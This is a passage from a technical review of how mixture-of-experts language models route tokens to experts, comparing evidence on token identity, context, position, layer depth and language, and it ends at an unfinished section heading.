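*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces experts with recognisable vocabularies to a 2017 translation model and describes some of their specialisation, such as experts for grammatical articles, as shallow. *ST-MoE* (2022) examined a model with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. Some encoder experts mainly processed punctuation, while others processed verbs, proper names or numbers. The decoder experts showed no meaningful specialisation in grammar or meaning.

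The paper attributes the difference to how the model was trained. The model learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so many of the decoder's tokens were placeholders that marked the gaps. The decoder also routed tokens in groups of 456, compared with 2,048 in the encoder. Smaller groups with more placeholders contain a narrower range of meanings to divide among experts. Today's language models are mostly decoders, but they do not usually train on this task, so the absence of specialisation in this decoder is weak evidence about them.

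As described earlier, Muennighoff and colleagues computed specialisation scores for OLMoE's vocabulary. A token does not score higher just for being common, so the scores avoid one problem with lists of top tokens.

### Replacing the router with a table

A more direct test of token identity is to choose the expert from it alone. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed table that assigns every vocabulary entry to one expert before training. The paper compared this method with Switch Transformer, an earlier design whose learned router uses the hidden state to select one expert per token. The table below gives perplexity on held-out Reddit discussions, where lower is better. A dense model with roughly the same computation per token scored 24.90.

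| Sparse layers | Experts per layer | Learned router (best setting) | Fixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| 1 | 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| 5 | 16 | 23.00 | 23.21 |

With a single sparse layer, the table did better than the learned router. It also did better on a larger collection of web text and books, at 26.99 against 27.41 for the learned router and 28.85 for the dense model. The learned router had a small advantage with five sparse layers of 16 experts. That setup is closer to current models, which have MoE layers throughout, but it changes the number of experts as well as the number of layers. Roller and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly in a single layer with 16 or 32 experts, and they suggest that a learned choice matters less when there are many experts.

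The content of the table mattered surprisingly little. Roller and colleagues' standard table spread frequent tokens over the experts to balance the load. Assigning tokens at random, without balancing, raised perplexity only from 23.16 to 23.22. Grouping tokens with similar embeddings raised it to 23.90, while separating similar tokens gave 23.17. Clusters can differ in size, which may explain part of the increase from grouping, although the random table was uneven too. At least in this setting, experts did not need coherent vocabularies like the "have, has, had" group in OpenMoE. Roller and colleagues separated similar tokens because they thought fine distinctions between them may need more capacity, which several experts can provide.

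A table that assigned experts by position in the text scored 25.07, slightly worse than the dense model. So splitting tokens among experts does not help by itself. Mohamud and colleagues' random routing, described above, led to the same conclusion. The split has to follow some useful property of the input, and token identity alone provides a large part of the benefit.

The table decides only which expert processes a token. The expert still receives the full hidden state, including what attention has added, so it can treat "bank" differently near "river" even if "bank" always goes to that expert. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work with routing based on token identity, but not that learned routers ignore context. The models in *Self-Routing* similarly learned to work with fixed coordinates.

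### Predicting experts from the token

Lasy and colleagues measured how closely a trained router follows token identity by building a lookup table from the router's decisions. They counted how often each expert processed each vocabulary entry in a training set, then predicted that the router would send each token in new text to the experts that had processed it most often. A second version used the current and previous tokens together.

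They scored the predictions with macro-F1. For a single expert, precision $P$ is the share of predicted selections that were correct, and recall $Q$ is the share of actual selections that the table predicted. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score over all experts. OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b both select one-eighth of their experts, so their chance levels are the same. If the load is even, picking the right number of experts at random scores about 0.125. Predicting every expert for every token scores about 0.22, because recall is perfect and precision is 0.125.

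| Model and layer | Current token | Current and previous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 |

If the table always names as many experts as the router selects, a score of 0.564 means it gets roughly four or five of eight experts right in OLMoE, and a score of 0.296 means it gets little more than one of four right in gpt-oss. Token identity therefore predicts a good deal of the routing in OLMoE but rather little in the middle of gpt-oss. Neither result supports replacing the router with a table. Much of the rest can be predicted from the residual stream, since Lasy and colleagues' classifiers on interpretable features scored 0.740 in the same OLMoE layer and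 0.730 in layer 12 of gpt-oss.

Part of the gap between the models may come from the method. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries, and the experiments used about a million tokens, or five per entry on average. Many entries must have appeared rarely or never, so the table has little or no data on them. Data on pairs of tokens are even sparser, so the gain from the previous token, between 0.04 and 0.07 throughout, is probably an underestimate. But sparse counts cannot explain the differences between gpt-oss layers, because the same text passes through all of them. The fall from 0.472 in layer 4 to 0.296 in layer 12 reflects a real change in how well the token predicts the experts.

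The table can also overstate how much token identity matters. A closing brace appears mostly in code, so it would predict the router's choice even if the router responded only to whether the surrounding text was code. To separate the effects of token and context, an experiment has to hold one fixed and change the other.

Lasy and colleagues also tested lists of top tokens similar to OpenMoE's. For each expert, they took the 100 tokens it processed most often and predicted that the expert was active in a passage if any highlighted token was on the list. The average F1 was 0.342 in OLMoE and 0.299 in gpt-oss. Since 15% of the test passages were positive, always predicting "active" would have scored 0.26. The lists did only slightly better, as one would expect if the same common tokens appear on most of them.

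### Recovering the token from the experts

Predicting the token from the selected experts works much better than the reverse. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat this as a privacy problem, since someone who can observe which experts are active might reconstruct a user's prompt. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text in 32-token pieces and recorded which four experts the model selected for each token in each of its 24 layers, but not the experts' order or weights.

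They then trained two decoders on these records and tested them on new text. A small neural network given the selections for one token identified that token 63.1% of the time and included it in its ten best guesses 84.3% of the time. A transformer given the selections for all 32 tokens together identified 91.2% of them correctly.

The 63.1% figure is the better measure of how much a token's own routing reveals about it, because the transformer can also use other information. It can use regularities of English, for example by filling in "of" between two words it has already identified. It can also use the routing of later tokens, since attention carries information about earlier tokens into the hidden states of later ones. Even 63.1% is high for a choice among 201,088 entries, and it is a lower limit, since a better decoder might recover more.

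Counting bits, or yes-or-no distinctions, shows how such coarse choices can identify a token. The number of ways to select 4 of 32 experts is 35,960, so one layer can carry at most

$$\log_2 \binom{32}{4} = \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 15.1 \text{ bits.}$$

Identifying one of 201,088 equally likely vocabulary entries takes 17.6 bits. The expert choices across 24 layers can carry at most 363 bits, or about 15 per layer, so one layer cannot distinguish the whole vocabulary, but two could in principle.

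Real routing uses less than this, because some selections are much more common than others. Nuriyev and Kulp measured the entropy of the selections in each layer, which is the average number of bits they carry. The entropies add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer. This total is an upper limit on the information in the whole record, because the layers partly repeat each other, especially layers 1 to 7.

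Many weak clues can also identify a token reliably when combined. Suppose a decoder must tell apart two equally common tokens, and in every layer the first goes to expert A 70% of the time and the second goes to expert B 70% of the time. Guessing the token from one layer's choice would be correct 70% of the time. If 24 layers gave independent clues, a majority vote would be correct about 98% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

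The two directions of prediction are related through mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about the other. For a token $T$ and its expert selections $E$, with $H$ standing for entropy,

$$I(T;E) = H(T) - H(T \mid E) = H(E) - H(E \mid T).$$

The mutual information between the token and its experts, $I(T;E)$, is the same in both directions, but it is a fraction $I(T;E)/H(T)$ of the token's information and a fraction $I(T;E)/H(E)$ of the routing information. Since $T$ has at most 17.6 bits, it can explain at most 17.6 bits of the routing. If the full routing record held 206 bits, over 90% of it would be left for other properties to explain, even if the token could be reconstructed perfectly from the experts. If repetition between layers reduced the record to 100 bits, the token could explain up to 18% of it.

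High reconstruction accuracy is therefore compatible with strong dependence on context. The argument does not settle the question for a single layer, because a token's 17.6 bits could cover all 8.6 bits of an average layer. The lookup tables are better evidence there. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test reconstruction from only some of the layers, so the accuracy they report could depend heavily on the early ones, where Lasy and colleagues' table also works best.

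### Why the router-blind part holds more about the token

Ye and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that routing correlates only weakly with surface features because the router "is not reading them". They measured how much information the visible and blind parts of the residual stream hold about three surface features (language, token identity and position in the text). They used normalised mutual information, which puts features with different numbers of possible values on a common scale, and limited the token test to the top 100 vocabulary entries. In all six models and every layer, the blind part held more information about all three features. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

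That goes too far. The router's choice depends on its input only through the visible part, so the selected experts cannot contain more information about the token than the visible part does:

$$I(T;E) \le I(T;x_{\text{vis}})$$

Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder succeeds on single tokens, so the visible parts of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers together contain a great deal of information about the token. The lookup table's score in layer 12 is low but still above chance, so some of that information is present even in the middle of the model. The measurements also agree on the overall pattern, since in gpt-oss the table works best in early layers, worst in the middle and somewhat better again in later layers.

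The blind part holds more about the token partly because it is much larger, with about 99% of the dimensions in gpt-oss-20b. Almost any small slice of the residual stream would hold less about the token than everything outside it. Ye and colleagues compare the two complete parts, so their result does not show that routers avoid token identity. A fairer test would compare the visible part with random slices that have the same number of dimensions. If the visible part held clearly less about the token than the random slices did, the router's directions would point away from token identity.

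Even that test would not measure how much of the routing depends on the token. Imagine a vocabulary of 1,024 equally common tokens and a router that sends half of them to expert 1 and the other half to expert 2, whatever the context. The visible part needs to hold only one bit, indicating which half the token belongs to. The blind part could hold all ten bits needed to identify the token. A probe would then find ten times as much token information in the blind part, even though the token fully determines the routing.

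Ye and colleagues also compared how the two parts group tokens. In layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, they sorted the visible parts of the hidden states into 32 clusters per layer, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. They did the same for the blind parts. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 1.1 different vocabulary entries for the blind part and 4.3 for the visible part. The blind part therefore groups tokens almost entirely by identity, and the visible part does so much less. Token identity clearly still helps to organise the visible part, because ten tokens drawn at random from ordinary text would nearly all be different.

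## Position in the text and neighbouring tokens

The claim that routing depends on position can mean two things. A router might treat the 200th token of a text differently from the 10th because of its position, or neighbouring tokens might tend to share experts wherever they are in the text. Neither implies the other. For example, if runs of similar routing begin and end at different places in different texts, neighbours share experts even though no expert is used more at any particular position. There is strong evidence in recent models that neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, but little evidence that absolute position affects routing.

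### How position reaches a router

Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds no position vector to the residual stream. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. RoPE rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. OpenMoE also uses RoPE, so Xue and colleagues are imprecise when they write that the router's input comes from token embeddings and position embeddings.

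A router's input can still reflect the number of earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Suppose every text starts with the same marker, and one attention head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. The marker then contributes a tenth of that head's output at the 10th token and a two-hundredth at the 200th. Attention runs before the router, so even the first layer's router could respond to the difference. This indicates position only roughly, since the marker's share barely changes from one token to the next.

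### Evidence on absolute position

Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, argue that position is crucial to routing. For their main evidence, they cut OLMoE off just before its first router, ran 256-token sequences through the truncated model, and trained logistic regression probes to predict a token's position from the router's normalised input.

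| What the probe predicts | Classes | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even position | 2 | 50% | 49.9% |
| First or second half | 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Which block of 64 tokens | 4 | 25% | 75.9% |
| Which block of 16 tokens | 16 | 6.3% | 41.8% |
| Exact position | 256 | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The probe easily recovers a token's coarse position but not its fine position, which Bershatsky and Oseledets attribute to the slowly rotating components of RoPE. The router may not use this information, because the probe's directions could lie in the router-blind part, where Ye and colleagues found more information about position than in the visible part. Comparing the probe's directions with the rows of the router's weight matrix would settle this. A probe trained on the token embeddings alone would help show how much of the result comes from word identity, since some words, such as those in titles,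 may be more common early in a text.

A more direct measurement in the same paper suggests the opposite. Bershatsky and Oseledets counted how often each expert was active at each position, using samples from a corpus of about 500,000 documents. In OLMoE, the rates fluctuated around an average, as expected if position hardly mattered. In Switch Transformer, some experts were much more active than others over long stretches. Bershatsky and Oseledets suggest this may be because Switch selects only one expert per token, or because of a software bug. They also gave Switch's encoder an empty input, which is far from normal use.

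Limits on expert capacity, like OpenMoE's, can make the number of tokens that experts process vary with position even if the router's choices do not. The Switch models also had a limit, of 64 tokens per expert. Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE dropped few tokens from ordinary pretraining text, even after position 1,500, but a large share of the later tokens in multilingual and instruction data.

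Xue and colleagues also plotted OpenMoE's routing by position. They saw some specialisation, though less than for token identity, and consecutive positions favoured similar experts. This similarity could arise because neighbouring tokens tend to share experts. Adjacent positions contain adjacent tokens from the same texts, so their averages will be correlated unless the sample is very large. Texts that start with the same template can also make an effect of token identity look like an effect of position, because they put the same tokens at the same positions.

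Bershatsky and Oseledets propose assigning experts by position as a simpler alternative to a router. Roller and colleagues had already tried this with their position table, and the resulting model did slightly worse than a dense one. Position is evidently a poor way to divide up tokens, so training should do little to make a router depend on it.

### The first token

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream in every layer depends only on which token it is. Without noise or capacity limits, the same first token therefore gets the same experts in every text. If a model puts the same start marker before every text, the first position will look completely specialised, although the router is responding to a token without context.

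First tokens also often act as attention sinks, which attract a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of their own meaning. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a few "super experts" were consistently and strongly active on sink tokens in two text collections. Sink tokens have a few very large entries in the residual stream, and normalisation shrinks the other entries, so the router's logits for these tokens probably depend mostly on those few. An average over positions that includes the first token can therefore show a position effect that comes from that token alone.

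### How often neighbours share experts

The best-known early figures come from *Mixtral of Experts*, which compared each token's experts with the next token's in eight collections of text. The ranges below give the lowest and highest figures across those collections.

| Measure | Chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top-1 expert | 12.5% | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% |
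| At least one expert in common | 46% | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% |

The chance rate in the lower row is high because each token uses two of only eight experts. By chance, the next token would use neither of those two with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%. Both chance rates assume that the model uses all its experts equally often.

Newer measurements come mostly from engineers who want to run MoE models faster. When a model is too large for a GPU's memory, they cache some experts in fast memory or prefetch them before the model needs them. Both work better if routing is predictable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model has fewer experts to load when more of those tokens use the same ones.

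Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured the share of a token's $k$ experts that a later token also uses, averaged over layers, on chat prompts. They compared this share with two baselines. The first is the overlap expected if all $N$ experts were used equally, which is $k/N$. The second is the overlap expected between unrelated tokens given how often the layer actually uses each expert, which is the earlier $\sum p_i^2$ divided by $k$.

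| Model | $k$ of $N$ | Even use | Actual popularity | Next token | Four tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 25.3% | 35.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 64 | 6.3% | 9.7% | 31.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 11.9% | 43.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 9.8% | 44.7% | 33.7% |
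| Qwen3.5-35B | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 33.2% | 22.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 29.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 of 512 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 42.0% | 28.1% |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, neighbouring tokens share about 3.4 of their eight experts, while the experts' popularity alone would predict slightly less than one. The effect is much larger in most of the models with many small experts than in Mixtral. The number of experts cannot fully explain this, since GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen2-57B both have 64 experts but differ widely in the size of the effect. Bershatsky and Oseledets also found that OLMoE and Switch kept using the same expert for longer runs of tokens than random routing would, particularly in the middle layers. They present this as support for their claim about position, but the finding concerns only neighbouring tokens.

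*A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) reports that consecutive tokens share nearly twice as many experts as under random routing, but its baseline assumes that all experts are used equally often. In Ranjan and colleagues' data, differences in expert popularity alone nearly double the expected overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Kimi-K2.5. A twofold increase over the even-use baseline is therefore weak evidence that neighbouring tokens share more experts than other pairs of tokens do.

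*Cacheable by Design?* (2026) traced Qwen3-30B-A3B on prose, code, mathematics and medical text and found that the next token reused an expert 44.4% of the time, close to Ranjan and colleagues' 43.1%. But its chance rate is 22.3%, so reuse is 2.0 times chance, compared with 3.6 times in Ranjan and colleagues' results. The most likely reason is that expert use is more uneven within a narrow kind of text. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated their chance rate, which is based on expert popularity, separately for 13 categories of task, it averaged 17.2% in this model, compared with 11.9% on their usual prompts.

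Caching experiments also separate popularity from recency. In *Cacheable by Design?*, a simulated cache that held the most recently used 13.4% of experts supplied 65.9% of those the model needed. A fixed set of experts supplied 59.2%, and a cache with perfect knowledge of the future supplied 79.1%. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) combined recency and frequency. With 30 experts cached per layer, its hit rate was 5.83% higher than with frequency alone but only 1.53% higher than with recency alone. So the order of tokens adds useful information, though popular experts account for much of the benefit of caching.

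Recent use is still a poor predictor of exactly which experts a token will be routed to. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) followed individual Mixtral runs and found that the cache tended to hold previously used experts rather than the ones selected next. This is consistent with the table, where neighbouring tokens in Mixtral share on average only 0.7 of their two experts.

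### Why neighbours share experts

The usual explanation for overlap in the experts chosen for neighbouring tokens is that these tokens attend to almost the same earlier text. Their embeddings differ, but attention adds similar information to their residual streams. The prefetching paper gives this as the cause, but repeated tokens, words split into several tokens, and the type of text could also produce overlap.

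Immediate repetition can explain very little of the overlap between neighbouring tokens' experts in ordinary text. Identical tokens should agree most in the first layer, where the router's input contains the embedding and the output of just one attention block. Yet in the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ranjan and colleagues found an overlap of 9.4% between neighbours, compared with 8.9% expected from expert popularity. If identical neighbours shared 80% of their experts there and all other pairs overlapped at the popularity rate, identical neighbours would need to make up only 0.7% of pairs to produce the whole difference. In Qwen3-235B, where the figures are 11.0% and 7.8%, they would need to make up about 4%. By the fourth layer, the overlap rises to 38.9% and 32.8% in the two models, although the text contains the same number of repetitions.

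Heavy repetition does affect which experts the router chooses. *TEAM* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many masked positions, and reports that the masked tokens go largely to the same experts. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar effect between separate requests. Prompts built from one template made the model begin many answers with identical text, and this shared wording explained most of the similarity that seemed to come from a shared task. The Jaccard similarity between requests in one category was 0.229, but it was only 0.092 among pairs whose answers had little text in common, barely above the 0.078 between categories.

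Words that consist of several tokens probably account for some of the overlap. *Mixtral of Experts* gives "self" in Python and "Question" in English as examples of words whose tokens often went to the same expert. But few words are five tokens long, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B 62% of the overlap beyond the popularity baseline remains four tokens later. In Qwen2-57B, by contrast, the excess falls from 6.4 percentage points at the next token to 0.2 four tokens later, as one would expect if the overlap came from words and short phrases.

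Text type explains part of the rest. If code and prose use different experts, two tokens from the same program will share more experts than a baseline calculated over mixed text predicts, however far apart they are. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a separate baseline for each category of task reduces the excess overlap between adjacent tokens from about 31 points to 27. Each category still contains many different texts, so a baseline for each text might reduce it further. Text type alone would give the same overlap at every distance, but the measured overlap falls steadily as tokens get further apart. Ranjan and colleagues measure overlap only up to a distance of four tokens. Measuring it between tokens hundreds of positions apart in the same text would show how much of the overlap is local.

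The overlap between the experts chosen for neighbouring tokens varies more across languages than across tasks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it averaged 47.7% across seven languages. Tokenizers split words in some languages into more pieces, which may contribute to the difference. This is unlikely to be the only cause, because the overlap was 3 to 5 points higher at all four distances.

In Qwen3-235B, draft tokens that the model rejected shared slightly more experts with the token before them than accepted tokens did (48.8% compared with 44.7%). Three other models with many small experts showed smaller differences in the same direction. Rejected tokens follow real text but are not what the model would have written, so they should overlap less if neighbours share experts because they fit together, as pieces of a word do. The result therefore favours shared context as the explanation, although rejections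 happen where text is hard to predict, so the pairs differ in other ways too. None of these studies excludes pairs within a word or repeated tokens, and none changes the context directly. A direct test would move the second token of a pair into an unrelated text and check whether it still shares as many experts with the first.

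## How routing changes from early to late layers

In the two Qwen3 models that Ranjan and colleagues measured layer by layer, neighbouring tokens share far more experts in the fourth layer than in the first, probably because the router's input contains more context by then. If so, a result from one layer may not hold in another, and some studies whose results seem to conflict on whether routing depends more on the token or its context may have examined different layers.

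### Why depth should matter

In the first layer, the router reads the sum of the token's embedding and one attention output, and only the attention output can distinguish one occurrence of "bank" from another. By layer 20, the sum contains the embedding, 20 attention outputs and 19 expert outputs, and the expert outputs also carry context because they were computed from vectors that already contained it. Wang and colleagues therefore expect routing to depend mainly on the token in early layers and increasingly on the context in deeper ones.

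The embedding stays in the residual stream unless later blocks cancel it, so a router in a late layer could still respond mainly to the embedding. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) divides the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into a token part and a context part and reports a cosine of about −0.35 between them, which is some evidence of cancellation. At that angle, if the context part were about three times as long as the token part, their sum would have no component in the token part's direction. GPT-2 has no experts, so this shows only that a transformer can partly overwrite token identity, not that routers stop responding to it.

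### 851 programs from one prompt

Hayashi and colleagues measured expert overlap by layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and selects 8 of 256 routed experts in each. They gave the model one prompt, asking for a C function to sort a million integers, most of them already in order. At points where several next tokens were plausible, they forced different choices and let the model continue from each. This produced 851 complete programs in 30 minutes.

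To find corresponding positions, they compiled the programs and grouped those that produced identical machine instructions. Programs within a group differed almost entirely in comments and blank lines. They then aligned the token sequences and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the experts chosen at each pair of positions, separating pairs with the same token from pairs with different tokens. "Matched" below means that both programs belong to the same group.

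| Layer | Same token, matched | Same token, unmatched | Different tokens, matched | Different tokens, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
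| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |

In matched programs, two occurrences of the same token share about seven of their eight experts in layer 0 and about six in the middle layers. Two different tokens share a little over one expert in layer 0 and nearly three in layer 14. Hayashi and colleagues call this a crossing pattern and conclude that token identity dominates routing in the input layers and context dominates it in the middle layers.

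Same-token pairs overlap more than different-token pairs in every layer, although the two trends run in opposite directions. Even in layer 14, where different tokens overlap most, same-token pairs overlap more than twice as much. The data therefore show that token identity matters less in the middle layers than at the start, but they don't show that context overtakes it. They may also understate the effect of context, because every program answers the same prompt and matched positions usually follow almost identical code. The overlap for a given token could fall much further if it appeared in two unrelated texts.

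Besides shared context, popular experts could also explain why different tokens overlap more in the middle layers. In layer 14, one expert processed 67% of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens would both use it 45% of the time, so it alone would contribute 0.45 shared experts on average, more than the 0.25 expected in total if the model used all 256 equally. A baseline that accounts for expert popularity in each layer would show how much of the rise remains. Different tokens overlap about equally in matched and unmatched programs (0.179 and 0.175 on average), which may suggest that the surrounding code structure adds little.

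A second measurement gives better evidence that context affects routing. Hayashi and colleagues took 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a fork and compared them step by step afterwards. Where both programs had the same token at the same step, the similarity between the experts chosen for it fell from 0.578 just after the fork to 0.294 after 200 steps, or from nearly six shared experts to fewer than four. Because the token was the same, the drop must come from the text since the fork, unless the kinds of token that matched also changed. They may have, because the share of positions with the same token fell from 20% to 2%, and the model routes some tokens more consistently than others. In the aligned programs, for example, the average similarity was 0.685 for keywords but 0.522 for numbers.

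For different tokens, similarity after the fork fell from 0.257 to 0.086. Both programs were still answering the same prompt, so the prompt and the popularity of certain experts may account for only about half of the 0.175 average in unmatched programs. This estimate is rough because, after 200 steps, one program may be in a comment while the other is in code.

The type of attention before the router made no detectable difference to overlap. Thirty of the model's layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary, and ten use full attention.

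These results come from one prompt and one model, and the alignment covered only about 26% of the token positions. But the lookup tables that Lasy and colleagues built for gpt-oss-20b show a similar decline on ordinary text, predicting experts best in layer 4 and worst in layer 12.

### The same words in gpt-oss-20b

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly by putting the word "apple" into an everyday text and into code, then plotting the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected in each layer. They also compared a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. In both cases, the first layer used largely the same experts in the two contexts, and the overlap declined in later layers. They kept the tokens fixed and changed the context much more than Hayashi and colleagues did, but they tested only one word and one sentence, and they plotted the results without giving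 numbers for the overlap.

Wang and colleagues note that their result contradicts OpenMoE's "context-independent specialization", which they believe resulted from insufficient training. This explanation is plausible because a model has to learn useful representations of context before its routers can respond to them. But they did not test it by tracking a model's routing during training.

Other evidence does not clearly support undertraining as the explanation. OLMoE-1B-7B trained on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly five times as many as OpenMoE, yet token identity predicts its routing better than it predicts gpt-oss-20b's. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the question. A better test would compare routing for the same words in the same contexts at successive checkpoints of one model. If undertraining were the cause, the overlap between the experts chosen for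 a word in different contexts should fall as training continues.

Hayashi and colleagues object that the OpenMoE analysis reported only one layer. This does not explain the result either, because that layer was not an early one and the others looked similar. The disagreement between OpenMoE and newer models therefore seems real, and its cause is unknown.

### Different languages, similar experts in the middle

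Translations are a useful test because they keep the meaning and change nearly all the tokens. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared English sentences with their translations into 12 languages in four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the routing probabilities over the tokens to get a distribution over experts. They then compared the English distribution $p$ with the translated one $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

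$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},$$

where $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and one bit if they have no experts in common. Because routing becomes more concentrated with depth, which affects the divergence, they also normalised it by entropy.

In Qwen3, routing for every language diverged strongly from English routing in the first and last layers and much less in between, giving a U-shaped curve. The other models showed the same pattern, with exceptions. If routing depended only on token identity, it should have diverged as much in the middle layers, since the tokens were just as different there.

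Middle-layer routing seems to respond to content that the model has extracted from the words. The low divergence alone doesn't show this, because averaging over a sentence hides which tokens share experts, so the middle layers could be using much the same mix of experts for any text. But medical and mathematical texts diverged most from general text in those layers, although by less than languages diverged from each other. And routing for Bambara, in which the models are barely competent, remained unlike routing for English in every layer.

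The models answered reading-comprehension questions better in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE, the correlation between accuracy and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95 in all middle layers, but in gpt-oss-20b it was only −0.40 to −0.60. The models also route related languages more similarly, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that this explains a small part of the relationship.

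Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same U-shape in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different method. They looked for language-exclusive experts, which are used mostly for one language, and found many in the early layers, few in the middle and more again towards the end.

### Changing the routing at different depths

To test whether similar routing helps performance, Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that were much more active on English mathematics or medicine than on general English text. They then increased these experts' logits, or forced the router to select them, in the middle layers only, while the model answered questions in other languages. The accuracies below are averages over the non-English languages, before and after the intervention.

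| Model | Layers changed | Experts boosted (maths / medicine) | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 / 23 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 / 2 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9 / 6 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains were mostly 1–2 percentage points, and extending the intervention slightly beyond these layers made the models worse. The useful range covered two-thirds of the layers in gpt-oss-20b, so it was not always narrow. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the choice of experts and the strength of the intervention for each model, which could inflate gains this small.

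Boosting mathematics experts slightly reduced accuracy on the English mathematics questions in all three models. This is evidence against the explanation that the boost improves mathematics in any language, regardless of similarity to English. English text was presumably already routed to these experts when they were useful. The intervention therefore supports the view that some non-English text fails to reach useful middle-layer experts, though the small gains in other languages suggest that this explains only part of the gap between languages. *RA-MoE* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, using English routing in the middle layers as a reference for other languages.

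Chen and colleagues did the reverse and prevented the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts. They measured accuracy on mathematics questions in that language and how consistently the model answered in it, and averaged both measures over eight languages.

| Layers where experts were blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
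| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking early experts mainly damaged understanding, especially in languages with little training data. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. With late experts blocked, the model often still got the mathematics right but answered in a different language. In French, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.0%, while language consistency fell from 88.0% to 3.6%.

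The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers have fewer language-exclusive experts, so blocking these experts changes less of the model. A fairer comparison would block the same number of experts, with similar shares of the language's tokens, at each depth. The contrast between early and late layers does not depend on such matching, because blocking experts at the two depths caused different kinds of failure.

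Chen and colleagues also steered middle-layer routing towards experts associated with English or Chinese. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose by 1.9 points with the English experts and 0.7 with the Chinese ones. Most of the gain from steering towards English experts came from the Swahili questions, where accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Accuracy in Japanese and German did not change. Steering early or late layers reduced performance.

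### Weak token patterns in early layers

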